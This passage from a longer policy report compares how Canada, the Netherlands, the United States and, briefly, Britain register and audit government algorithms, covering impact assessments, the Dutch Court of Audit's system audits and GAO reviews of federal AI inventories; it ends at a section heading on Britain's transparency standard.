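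Peer review is the best official answer to the problem of self-assessment. Bitar and colleagues argue that outside experts can check the risks and guard against conflicts of interest. But departments choose their own reviewers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Only systems at Level II or above need a review, so no reviewer sees a system that a department wrongly rates at Level I. The 2023 directive also called for experts to review the system, but not explicitly to check the questionnaire.

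Human involvement also has limits. Bitar and colleagues acknowledge that officials tend to treat a computer's output as neutral, so an official making the final decision may just accept the system's recommendation.

Even so, the assessments have been useful to people outside government. William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer who has criticised the process, follows them because they are the main public source on the systems that affect his clients. In one case IRCC also published its analysis of how a work permit tool for young people treated different groups. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants. They would have learned very little from the score alone. Departments had rarely released such analysis, and Tao called such disclosure "unheard of".

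### What the government's reviews changed

The directive originally required a review every six months, but the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise. Bitar and colleagues wrote that their team was almost always working on a review, which left less time to help departments follow the rules.

Their own review, the third, found more serious problems. The directive left out decisions about federal employees. It covered systems that "recommend" a decision, and some officials took this to mean systems with a smaller role were exempt. Departments had to test their data for bias but not the model, and they did not have to publish anything about peer reviews. The directive also promised people a "meaningful explanation" of decisions without defining the term.

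The resulting changes took effect on 25 April 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The directive now covered hiring, performance management and security screening of federal employees. Departments had to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, and the questionnaire now included questions about why they wanted to automate. Departments had until April 2024 to bring existing systems into compliance, and reviews would take place every two years.

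The fourth review, which began in 2024, paid more attention to whether departments were obeying. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed that an assistant deputy minister sign a compliance report before each launch and that the Secretariat publish a summary every year. This would still be self-reporting, but a named official would have to answer for a false statement. Officials also proposed to:

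- end the exemption for the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other parliamentary watchdogs
- define unacceptable uses, such as police acting against someone solely because of a predicted crime score
- require departments to record complaints and the occasions when staff overrule a system
- drop the duty to release source code, because the government no longer required it for other software.

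A companion document, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have extended public notice to Level I and required a senior official to approve systems at Levels I and II. It would also have required departments to test systems for accuracy and asked peer reviewers to examine the completed questionnaire.

Some respondents wanted much more. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for continuous monitoring of advanced AI and for mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group wanted safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power.

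The final amendments differed somewhat from the proposals. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2026 guidance, departments must approve their assessments when they update them, and the Secretariat's chief information office is responsible for overseeing compliance. The questionnaire has grown from about 60 questions in 2021 to 106, and now covers how well a system works for people of different backgrounds. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper that adapts an American risk framework to Canadian rules.

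### The 2025 register

People consulted during the third review had asked for a public register of automated decision systems. The government launched a register of AI systems on 28 November 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Because this register covers AI systems rather than automated decision systems, it can leave out rule-based software that the directive covers and include AI that has nothing to do with decisions about people.

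Officials compiled the register from existing records, including published impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access to information requests. According to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, they then sent the entries to departments to check. They called the result a "minimum viable product", a basic version for gathering feedback. Institutions could choose whether to report pilots.

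The register lists 409 systems from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, 44% were still in development and 39% were in operation. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

Departments certainly skipped far fewer assessments than the gap between the 409 entries and the 22 assessments published by August 2024 might suggest. Only about 160 of the systems were in operation, and many of the other entries describe tools such as document search and chatbots for staff. Others belong to exempt bodies such as the Canada Revenue Agency, which lists a system that looks for fraudulent transactions in billions of records.

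Internal systems that only officials use can still affect the public. The employment department has a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The border agency has one that searches across datasets to flag high-risk travellers and goods, using 28 banks of personal information. Both resemble the examples of covered systems in the directive's scope guide, though a system's age or a national security exemption could put it out of scope.

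At least one entry seems to match a published assessment. The employment department lists a model that finds employment insurance claims where a recalculation would change nothing, and it has published an assessment of a model for sorting older claim recalculations. The register doesn't link to assessments, so readers have to match them themselves. Teresa Scassa, a law professor, suggested adding links, and in *Canada's proposed AI Register* she also proposed that each entry state whether an assessment exists, even if it is not public. With that information and a note on whether the directive applies, anyone could count the missing assessments.

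Officials used the assessments to build the register, so the overlap between the two lists cannot show how many systems are missing from both. An independent list would be a better test. Joanna Redden of Western University had already compiled a database of hundreds of federal uses of AI, according to Global News.

The entries contain little information about how officials work with the systems. Das and colleagues found that the entries rarely mention how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise mistakes. Many describe what a tool should achieve, such as a smaller backlog, without acknowledging that the tool could be wrong. An applicant could learn from the register that a department uses a system, but probably not whether an officer can overrule it.

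The government consulted the public on the register between January and March 2026. By June it was drafting a second version, which it plans to publish by the end of the year. It originally committed to covering how each model was trained and what officials had done about bias, but the 2025 version has no fields for either.

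## Dutch algorithm registers and the audits that tested them, 2020 to 2026

Dutch public bodies, like Canadian departments, mostly decide for themselves what to publish about their algorithms. But the Dutch national auditor has also tested individual systems at some of these bodies, so readers can compare what agencies report with what the auditor found.

### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

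System Risk Indication, or SyRI, was a national system for detecting fraud. It linked personal data from bodies such as the tax authority and the employee insurance agency, and flagged people for possible investigation. Campaign groups took the government to court, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the judges nor the people flagged could check how it worked.

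The case went to a civil court because Dutch administrative courts review decisions, and choosing to use an algorithm does not legally count as one. The legal scholars Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands* that this ruling and several others require public bodies to disclose the data and assumptions behind an automated decision so that the person affected can challenge it.

In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's benefits department wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of benefits. From April 2013 the department used a model to rank benefit applications by their risk of error, and staff checked as many of the top-ranked ones by hand as they had time for. One of the model's inputs was nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority judged its use discriminatory. The department stopped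 using the model that July, according to *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer).

Staff handled every application the model selected, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have protected these parents. According to the news site DutchNews.nl (2021), Amnesty International concluded that the tax authority's secrecy had left the parents stuck in opaque legal procedures with no effective remedy. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

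### What a register entry contains

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public algorithm registers in September 2020. Both started with only a few systems and described them in plain language. Utrecht later set up its own. A national register followed in 2022, partly because of a parliamentary motion after the benefits scandal.

An entry in the national register describes what an algorithm is for, what data it uses and what role officials play. It also shows the algorithm's risk category (high-risk, impactful or other) and whether the organisation has done an impact assessment. This may be a data protection impact assessment, which covers privacy, or the broader Impact Assessment on Human Rights and Algorithms. Canada's register does not show whether an assessment exists.

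The Dutch register is also broader than the Canadian one because it covers all kinds of algorithms, not only AI. A decision tree that settles pension claims belongs in it, as would a scheme like Robodebt.

Registration is voluntary, and so are some of the fields. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, have asked the government who will check that organisations fill in all the relevant fields properly.

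### The 2021 study and its audit framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit began its first investigation into algorithms in early 2020 and published the results in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It asked the ministries for their most important algorithms that predict something or recommend an action and substantially affect government behaviour or decisions about people and businesses. The ministries reported 86, of which 29 made decisions automatically.

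Almost no ministry had a complete central list to work from. Some told the auditors that this study was the first step towards a realistic picture of what they used. Officials also wanted practical standards for checking algorithms, but the existing ones dealt separately with matters such as privacy and information security. The Court therefore combined them into an audit framework with five parts:

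- **Governance and accountability:** whether the algorithm has a clear purpose, who is responsible for it, and what the organisation has agreed with suppliers.
- **Model and data:** whether the data are good enough, whether the model is biased, and whether anyone tests its output.
- **Privacy:** whether the organisation follows data protection law and collects only the data it needs.
- **IT controls:** who can see or change the system, and whether there are backups.
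- **Ethics:** whether the system is fair, explainable, safe and respectful of human autonomy. The auditors assess this through the other four parts.

The Court tested the framework on three systems: a decision tree that recommends extra checks on applications, a tool that detects unusual objects for inspectors, and facial recognition for entry to a building. Two of the three owners could not show that basic IT controls were in place. One system deleted data to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether it had treated people fairly. Another did not show staff why it had flagged an application, because the agency wanted them to investigate for themselves.

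The Court concluded that the algorithms were not black boxes, because it had been able to examine them, and that automatic decisions occurred only in simple administrative tasks that did not affect citizens. A year later, its own work contradicted the second finding when it audited four systems that could automatically approve applications, including those for state pensions and rent allowance. The 2021 overview had depended on what ministries chose to submit, and they had interpreted the term "algorithm" in different ways.

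### Nine systems, six failures

For the 2022 audit, the Court collected candidates from its earlier list, other inventories, news reports and its own audit teams. It chose nine systems that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. The failure rate therefore cannot be applied to government algorithms in general.

A system failed if the auditors found a high remaining risk on any of the framework's key points.

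| Organisation | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing agency | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Fine collection agency | Matches number plates to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Sorts applications for Covid-19 business grants by risk | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
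| Tax authority's benefits department | Assesses applications for rent allowance | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several points |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several points |
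| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed on several points |

The three systems that passed were all technically simple. Four other simple systems failed, as did the two complex ones, the police forecasts and the photo checker. None of the six organisations that failed knew whether access to the system and its data was limited to the staff who needed it.

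The Dutch police's Criminality Anticipation System learns from historical data. If two neighbourhoods each had 100 offences a year, but police patrolled one more heavily and recorded 60 offences there and only 30 in the other, a model trained on those records would rate the first neighbourhood twice as risky. Sending even more patrols there in response could widen the gap in the records the following year. The police had not checked their system for bias and could not rule out this problem, though the auditors did not establish that it had occurred. The police also had not done a privacy assessment, and they had collected data on nationality that the system did not use.

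The identity office had outsourced its photo checker without a clear agreement on how the software should work. As a result, the office did not know which features of a photo the software assessed and could not check whether it rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often than others.

The enterprise agency's algorithm approved low-risk grant applications by itself, and businesses received the money within five days. Staff handled all other applications, so the algorithm never rejected anyone on its own. This design is sensible, but the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so it could not show that it was approving and refusing the right applications.

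### What audits reveal and what they cost

A register entry contains only what an organisation knows about its system and is willing to publish. The identity office did not know how its software judged photos, so it could have written an honest entry that left this out. The police could truthfully have written that their forecasts did not use nationality, which would have reassured readers without telling them whether the forecasts were biased.

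Auditors can ask for proof, such as the supplier's contract, the list of people with access or the results of a bias test. Many of the problems in the 2022 audit came to light because an organisation could not produce such proof. The auditors also questioned untested assumptions. Organisations that process applications in bulk often assumed that everything was working if there were no error messages, but a system can lose someone's application without producing one. Comparing what went in with what came out shows whether this has happened.

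The main drawback of audits is that they cover few systems. At nine systems a year, the Court would need 111 years to test the 1,000 algorithms that were in the national register by September 2025. Audits also take agency staff time and require skilled auditors with access to the models. It makes sense to save audits for the riskiest systems, but auditors need a reasonably good list to find those systems. The Court started from its 2021 inventory and still had to add to it from other sources.

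### Which systems were repaired or stopped

None of the six systems that failed was shut down immediately. The state secretary for digitalisation asked technology and privacy officers in the departments whether the systems could responsibly stay in use while organisations fixed them, and their answers satisfied her that they could. This was another form of self-assessment, since the officers worked for the departments whose systems had failed.

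According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's summary of her reply, the organisations had started working on the problems, but the summary does not mention any completed repairs. Some organisations rejected parts of the findings. The Court called the responses from the police and the migration service particularly worrying, and said the responsible minister should ask both to deal with the risks.

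The Court had also wanted to test two risk models that were no longer in use when it started. One was the benefits department's model. The other was a 2019 pilot at the Social Insurance Bank to detect misuse of personal care budgets. The minister ended the pilot because using the model nationwide would have required a change in the law. The auditors noted that stopping the two models meant the benefits department needed more staff to check applications and the bodies that grant care budgets had fewer warnings of misuse.

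The Court has since tested more algorithms in its yearly audits of ministries. It has asked for improvements to the algorithm Customs uses to check strategic goods passing through the country.

### The 2024 survey

The third investigation covered many more organisations in much less depth. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer asked 70 national bodies to list the AI systems they were using or had tried out in the previous five years, and all of them replied. The survey left out military and national security systems, chatbots that officials used on their own initiative, and simple rule-based software like the decision trees in the 2022 audit.

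The organisations reported 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended; the status of the other five was unknown. Only 22 systems, or 5%, were in the national register.

That percentage makes the register look worse than it was, because organisations did not have to register every experiment or abandoned project. But even if all 22 entries described systems in use, the register would have included only 18% of the 120.

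The Court also asked whether organisations had assessed the risks of the 287 systems they were using or testing. They had for 132, had not for 81, and did not know for the other 74. So 54% of the systems had no known risk assessment, although organisations may have assessed some of the 74 and lost track. Some said it was too early to assess an experiment, which is reasonable if the experiment does not affect real people. But organisations had also done no assessment for a third of the systems they themselves considered high-risk, which is harder to excuse.

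The assessments that existed were hard to compare. Most were privacy assessments, but organisations also counted quick scans, security reviews and business cases as assessments. One organisation had tried the human rights assessment, found it unsuitable for its system and used its own framework instead. For 42 of the 120 systems in use, organisations could not say whether the system was performing as they had hoped.

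In answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government agreed that thorough risk analysis was important and pointed to existing tools for it.

### The incentive to rate a system as low-risk

The survey used the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, which places strict requirements on high-risk systems and none on minimal-risk ones. Organisations rated 155 of their 287 systems as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk, and did not know how to rate the other 42.

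The Netherlands Court of Audit argued that letting organisations rate their own systems gives them a reason to choose a low rating. An agency that rates its system as high-risk must do a lot of work, including checking data quality and accuracy and assessing the effects on people's rights. Choosing "minimal" avoids this work, and the agency may never have to defend that choice to an outsider. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, said in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* that some form of oversight was needed to give parliament confidence in the safeguards for higher-risk systems.

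The incentive is strongest when an agency builds its own software, because it has to both classify the system and meet most of the requirements that follow. Organisations had built 115 of the 287 systems entirely in-house and rated 17 of those as high-risk.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings were unreliable. Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints, and one rated its system as minimal risk, another as limited and the third as high. The Court acknowledged that the three may have used their systems differently, which could explain the different ratings because a system's risk category depends on its use. Some organisations also described their ratings as provisional. The Court did not check any of the ratings, so the survey shows that organisations had a motive to underrate their systems, but not how often they did so. To find that out, independent reviewers would have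 to rate a sample of the same systems without seeing the original ratings.

### Municipalities and the data protection authority

The Court's investigations covered national bodies, but local and regional authorities use most of the AI in the Dutch public sector, according to the data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024). The data protection authority concluded that the conditions for democratic control of these systems were not good enough. The elected councils, audit offices, ombudsmen and media that are supposed to oversee them have limited capacity and expertise.

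Journalists had already described some uses of algorithms that residents might want to know about. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) reported that Nissewaard, Brielle and Goirle used risk profiles to decide which welfare recipients to investigate further, and that Deventer was experimenting with them. Twenterand profiled residents to map debts and "care problems".

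Verboeket and van den Brink note that municipalities have published most of the entries in the national register. But a municipality can be missing from it simply because registration is voluntary. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group that studied municipalities' compliance with privacy law, called for requiring municipalities to register their algorithms and publish their impact assessments. It was not convinced by the objection that publishing the assessments would reveal sensitive information.

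The data protection authority has coordinated algorithm oversight since 2023. In October 2024 it set out conditions under which organisations may use software to select people for checks without a specific law authorising it. Organisations must test for discrimination beforehand and at regular intervals. A person must meaningfully review a case before any legal consequences follow, and the selection must not have other significant effects. Anyone who then receives a decision must be able to find out that risk selection played a part.

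Researchers compared these conditions with practice at several public service bodies in 2025. The results appear in the interior ministry's response to the study, a June 2026 letter to parliament titled *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026). The organisations said that an employee always reviewed a selected case before making a decision. But testing for discrimination was not yet routine, and decision letters did not mention that software had selected the case. The researchers also thought organisations might fail to recognise some of their tools as risk selection and so not know that the conditions applied. The study was small and relied on what organisations said about themselves, so actual practice could be better or worse than it found.

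### The register in 2025 and 2026

Parliament has repeatedly pressed the government to fill the register. In early 2025 Jesse Six Dijkstra, a member of the Tweede Kamer, proposed a motion describing it as very sparsely filled. According to another motion, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Bescherming persoonsgegevens en digitale grondrechten* (2025), the government had not carried out an earlier request to publish its automated selection tools. Without clear documentation, according to the same motion, nobody can tell whether an official has meaningfully reviewed a decision or simply followed the software.

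The register grew from 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 to 1,000 by 9 September, when the state secretary for digitalisation wrote to parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The state secretary did not think the time was right for a legal duty to register. He preferred to develop the government's guidance on algorithms into standards that auditors could check, and he asked the central government's audit service to test whether the entries were accurate and complete.

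Neither the growth nor the length of a ministry's list is a good measure of completeness. The Ministry of General Affairs, for example, has only one entry because it listed its algorithms and assessed their impact in 2024, and found only one that qualified.

In June 2026 the interior ministry still described filling the register as work in progress. A few months earlier, DutchNews.nl (2026) had reported that the probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risk. The service was not one of the 70 organisations in the Court's 2024 survey.

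## The first United States federal inventories, 2020 to 2023

Registration is still voluntary in the Netherlands, but in December 2020 a US presidential order required federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI. Two years later, Congress wrote a similar requirement into law. Many agencies published nothing at first. In 2023, government auditors examined the inventories of 20 large agencies and found gaps or errors in 15.

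### What Executive Order 13960 required

President Donald Trump signed the order on 3 December 2020, seven weeks before he left office. An executive order binds agencies under the president's control, but any later president can withdraw it. This one set nine principles for government AI, including accuracy, security and regular monitoring. It also set a timetable, which appears in the Federal Register (2020), the government's official journal:

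1. Within 60 days, the Chief Information Officers Council, a committee of senior technology officials, would issue instructions for the inventories.
2. Within another 180 days, and every year after that, each agency would list the AI it was using or planning to use.
3. Within 120 days of finishing its inventory, the agency would publish it.
4. Within the same 120 days, the agency would draw up plans to fix or retire any AI already in use that did not comply with the order.
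5. Agencies would then "strive" to carry out those plans within 180 days, as far as their existing resources allowed.

The order was more ambitious than New York's annual reports or the Dutch register, which only describe systems, because it required plans to fix or retire systems. But an official in the same agency approved each plan, and the public could not enforce the order in court.

Federal inventories count use cases, which are applications of AI to particular tasks, rather than pieces of software. An agency that uses one image-recognition program for three tasks could therefore list it three times.

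The exemptions were broad:

- The order did not apply to the Department of Defense, to agencies that work wholly in intelligence, or to 19 independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.
- Other agencies could leave out classified and sensitive uses, and AI in national security systems.
- AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map software, did not count.
- Neither did AI research and development.

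John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, that agencies interpret these exemptions for themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the tax agency had 126 active AI use cases in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public list would have shown fewer than half.

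The Council issued its instructions in October 2021, about eight months late, and told agencies to publish by March 2022. Its template required details such as how far along a project was and whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Agencies apparently did not have to describe their data or models in any depth or report whether the AI worked, though some chose to publish test results.

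### What Congress added in 2022

The inventory became a legal duty on 23 December 2022, when the U.S. Congress's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) took effect as part of the annual defence bill. The act made the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, responsible for requiring the inventories. The duty lasts five years.

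The Act's main advantage was that a new president could not simply withdraw it. It also covered independent regulators, and its inventory section contained no general exemption for research. Defence and intelligence remained exempt, and agencies still had to publish only "to the extent practicable". Congress encouraged OMB to set up a single public directory but did not require one.

The Act did not repeat the order's requirement to fix or retire systems, and it set no penalty for an agency that failed to publish an inventory.

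### How Stanford researchers checked the government's progress

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined how well the government had carried out the 2020 order, a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They did their research in October and November 2022, just before Congress passed the inventory law.

The researchers read the three texts line by line and listed each instruction that an official "shall" do something. They left out one whose deadline had not yet passed, leaving 45 requirements. They then searched public sources for evidence that someone had carried out each one. An instruction to publish a report within 90 days was easy to check, unlike an instruction to "consider" something. Where the wording was ambiguous, they assumed that agencies were acting in good faith.

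Their abstract reports that they could verify "fewer than 40 percent" of the requirements, but the detailed results give a lower figure of about 27%, or 12 requirements. (The text of the paper gives 11, which does not fit its own percentages.) They found that officials had missed the deadline for seven others, and could not determine what had happened with the remaining 26. For the 2020 order alone, they could not determine the status of 75% of the requirements.

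This is weak evidence that agencies ignored their orders, because the unknown group is large and officials may have done some of the work without publishing it. It is stronger evidence that nobody outside government could tell whether agencies had complied. The researchers also found clear failures by central agencies. OMB was supposed to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021 and had not done so a year later.

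### Looking for inventories at 220 agencies

The order did not name the agencies it covered, so the researchers had to work this out. They started with 278 agencies in an official directory and removed the defence and intelligence agencies and the 19 independent regulators, which left 220. They looked for each agency's inventory in four places: the web address where it was supposed to be, the wider web, the agency's own site, and the government's AI.gov library. If a parent department's inventory included an agency's AI, they gave the agency credit.

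Because many small agencies may have had no AI to report, the researchers repeated the count for agencies with more than 400 employees, and again for large agencies they knew had used machine learning.

| Group | Agencies | No published inventory | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All agencies possibly covered | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| More than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Known to have used machine learning | 49 | 23 | 47% |

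The last group came from an earlier report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. A large team had searched 142 major departments and agencies for uses of machine learning as of 2019. The report served the same purpose as an independent list, but it was used to check whether agencies had reported at all, not whether they had reported every system.

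The 47% is the most useful of the three figures because the missing inventories in this group are hard to explain by a lack of AI. Some of the 23 agencies might have stopped using their systems since 2019 or considered them exempt. But the earlier report was three years old and covered only machine learning, so it probably missed other agencies that used AI and published no inventory.

### What the published inventories left out

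Customs and Border Protection uses facial recognition to check travellers entering and leaving the country. The agency had published six privacy assessments of its border biometrics work and built a public website about it. But its parent department, Homeland Security, did not list the facial recognition system in its inventory, although it listed other uses of AI by the agency.

The housing department published a statement that it had no relevant AI, though the earlier report had found at least one use there. Lawrence and colleagues counted the department as having published in their analysis of all 220 agencies, but not in their analysis of agencies known to use machine learning.

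The Energy Department's inventory listed 45 use cases from only three of its offices. The department's fossil fuel office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020 but did not appear in the list. Many of those projects may have been exempt research, so their absence is weaker evidence of incomplete reporting than the absence of the border system. At the Interior Department, the Geological Survey reported 55 of the 65 use cases, and some of these were joint projects with other Interior agencies that reported nothing.

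Most departments published a single list for all their agencies. If an agency was missing from the list, readers could not tell whether it had no AI or had not answered its department's request. New York City at least recorded which agencies had reported no tools.

More inventories appeared after the Stanford researchers released their first findings in December 2022, and the researchers later named eight agencies that had since published a list or an explanation. In Senate testimony the following May, Lynne Parker (2023), a former White House AI official, said that twenty departments and agencies had catalogued their uses of AI. Agencies therefore started late, as the Stanford figures show, but partly caught up within six months.

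Some organizations only loosely part of the government had still not published inventories. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, told FedScoop that it intended to comply with the order. The passenger railway Amtrak would not comment.

### The Government Accountability Office's 2023 audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in December, covers 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned use cases for fiscal year 2022, and three said they had none. GAO left out the Department of Defense, which it had covered in separate reports.

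Reviewers compared each inventory with the Council's template, looked for duplicates and obvious errors, and questioned officials. Only five agencies had supplied all the required information for every use case. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some omitted a project's stage or whether the entry could be released. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

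The missing stages make the total hard to interpret. According to GAO, agencies had 228 use cases in operation and 516 in planning. Another 151 had labels that were not in the template, such as "exploratory". The stage of the remaining 346, or 28% of the entries, was unknown, so a reader could not tell whether the government was using the AI or only considering it.

The totals also depended heavily on what agencies chose to count. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, NASA and the Department of Commerce had reported the most use cases, with more than 300 at NASA and 285 at Commerce. In a later count for 2023, GAO gave NASA 33 and Commerce 49. Neither agency is likely to have stopped using most of its AI within a year. The Stanford researchers had found 49 entries in Commerce's public inventory in late 2022, so the figure of 285 may include plans and other entries that the department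 sent to OMB but did not publish.

Many of the entries had little to do with decisions about people. They included choosing rock samples for planetary rovers and analysing drone photographs. Others, such as using cameras and radar to detect activity at the border, could affect someone's liberty. The inventories listed all of these together, so a total of 1,200 does not show how many could do serious harm.

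GAO checked whether agencies had filled in their inventories properly. It did not test individual systems, as the Dutch audit of 2022 had. Its method was also not designed to find systems that agencies had left out, so an agency could have passed with an inventory that omitted its most controversial AI.

### What happened to the 35 recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten of the agencies agreed with theirs, and most of the rest partly agreed or took no position. By July 2025, more than a year and a half later, three agencies had carried out four recommendations between them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The other 16 had not completed any. The individual entries on GAO's website show which kinds of work got done:

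| Recommendation | Number | Completed by July 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct and complete the agency's inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Finish a plan to fix or retire systems that breach the 2020 order | 10 | 0 |
| Review the agency's powers to regulate AI and plan how to use them | 4 | 1 |
| Carry out government-wide tasks, such as guidance and staffing | 6 | 3 |

None of the four completed recommendations improved an inventory. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, completed two about temporary job exchanges that could bring AI experts into agencies. The Department of Transportation completed another by sending the Office of Management and Budget its plan on regulating AI.

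The fourth recommendation asked OMB to publish a schedule for its future AI policies. OMB objected that President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI already contained one, and GAO accepted this in July 2024. Trump withdrew the order after returning to office in January 2025, but GAO still counted the recommendation as complete in July 2025.

Some agencies had acted on recommendations that remained open. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs submitted their 2023 inventories, but GAO found that they still lacked required information. Transportation submitted an inventory that followed the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. Several others promised to finish by the end of 2024. In testimony to Congress in 2025, GAO again listed the Veterans Affairs inventory as unfinished.

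The ten unfinished plans are a bigger problem than the missing fields, because the plans were supposed to get agencies to act on their inventories. Without one, an agency could publish a complete inventory that included a system it knew to be inaccurate, and keep using that system.

### Why so many agencies fell short

Unclear definitions explain some of the errors. Two federal laws passed within a few years of each other defined AI differently, and agencies had their own definitions. The 2020 order took its definition from a 2019 defence law, which included any technique "designed to approximate a cognitive task". GAO describes rule-based programs, such as tax preparation software, as an early form of AI, so two careful officials could disagree about whether to list one. This may well be why two inventories included systems that were not AI.

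The exemption for commercial products was also unclear. Lawrence and colleagues point out that it might cover ChatGPT even when an agency relied on it for important work. OMB has since given more precise instructions. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), for example, sorts use cases into pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired, and requires agencies to include AI inside larger systems.

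Any reasonable definition of AI includes facial recognition, so the border agency more likely left it out of its inventory because of how it read the exemptions or because of poor communication with its parent department. A better definition would not fix either problem.

Late guidance caused delays. The Council issued its inventory instructions eight months late, in October 2021, so agencies could not start on time. But that delay does not explain why so many agencies had published nothing 13 months later. Agencies also could not write the plans required by the AI in Government Act until OMB issued the guidance those plans were supposed to follow, which it did in March 2024, nearly two and a half years late. The White House science office never told agencies which of them had to meet certain requirements of the 2019 order.

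Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of expertise and committed leadership, made worse by vague rules. They cite an estimate that less than 2% of people who completed doctorates in machine learning in 2020 went to work for government, while 60% went into industry. They also found that preparation helped. The health department, which already had an AI strategy, published a detailed plan for regulating AI that identified 11 relevant laws, while the Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan.

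Scarce expertise is a convincing explanation for the unfinished plans to fix or retire systems, since someone has to test a system to find out whether it is accurate. It is less convincing for the missing inventories, because listing a system's name, purpose and stage takes little expertise. The border agency had already written far more than that about its facial recognition. Agencies mainly needed someone senior enough to make every office reply. Drew Myklegard, the deputy federal chief information officer, was optimistic that practice would help. As the third year of collection began, he said agencies had a better idea of what they were buying and were getting better at sorting the data, according to FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories*.

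Agencies also had different reasons to disclose. The ocean and weather agency, NOAA, reported 36 of the 49 use cases in Commerce's public inventory. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that a long list may have helped NOAA show why its AI work deserved funding, which it later received. The border agency had less to gain from drawing more attention to facial recognition. Officials may also have doubted that an order from a departing president would last. The researchers did not test these suggestions.

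These problems probably continued mainly because there was no penalty. Neither the order nor the Act set an automatic consequence for an agency that published nothing or ignored GAO's advice for 18 months. OMB, which was supposed to oversee the other agencies, had missed its own deadlines.

Public pressure may have helped a little. Eight agencies are known to have published inventories after the Stanford findings, and all but one are subject to a law that gives OMB more control over their finances. The researchers took this as a sign that the White House can get agencies to comply when it presses them. The effect did not always last. The Small Business Administration was one of the eight, but in May 2026 GAO found that it had no procedures for publishing its inventory.

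## Britain's transparency standard, 2021 to 2026

In November 2021 the British government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies could use to describe their algorithms to the public. The standard was voluntary at first, and hardly any public bodies used it. The first US federal inventories were compulsory, but many agencies still published nothing. In February 2024 the British government made its standard compulsory for central departments, and by August 2026 public bodies had published 136 records.

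The standard followed a public row over exam grades. In 2020, when Covid-19 prevented exams, officials estimated grades with an algorithm that unfairly favoured pupils at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI* lists the case alongside Robodebt.

### What a record contains

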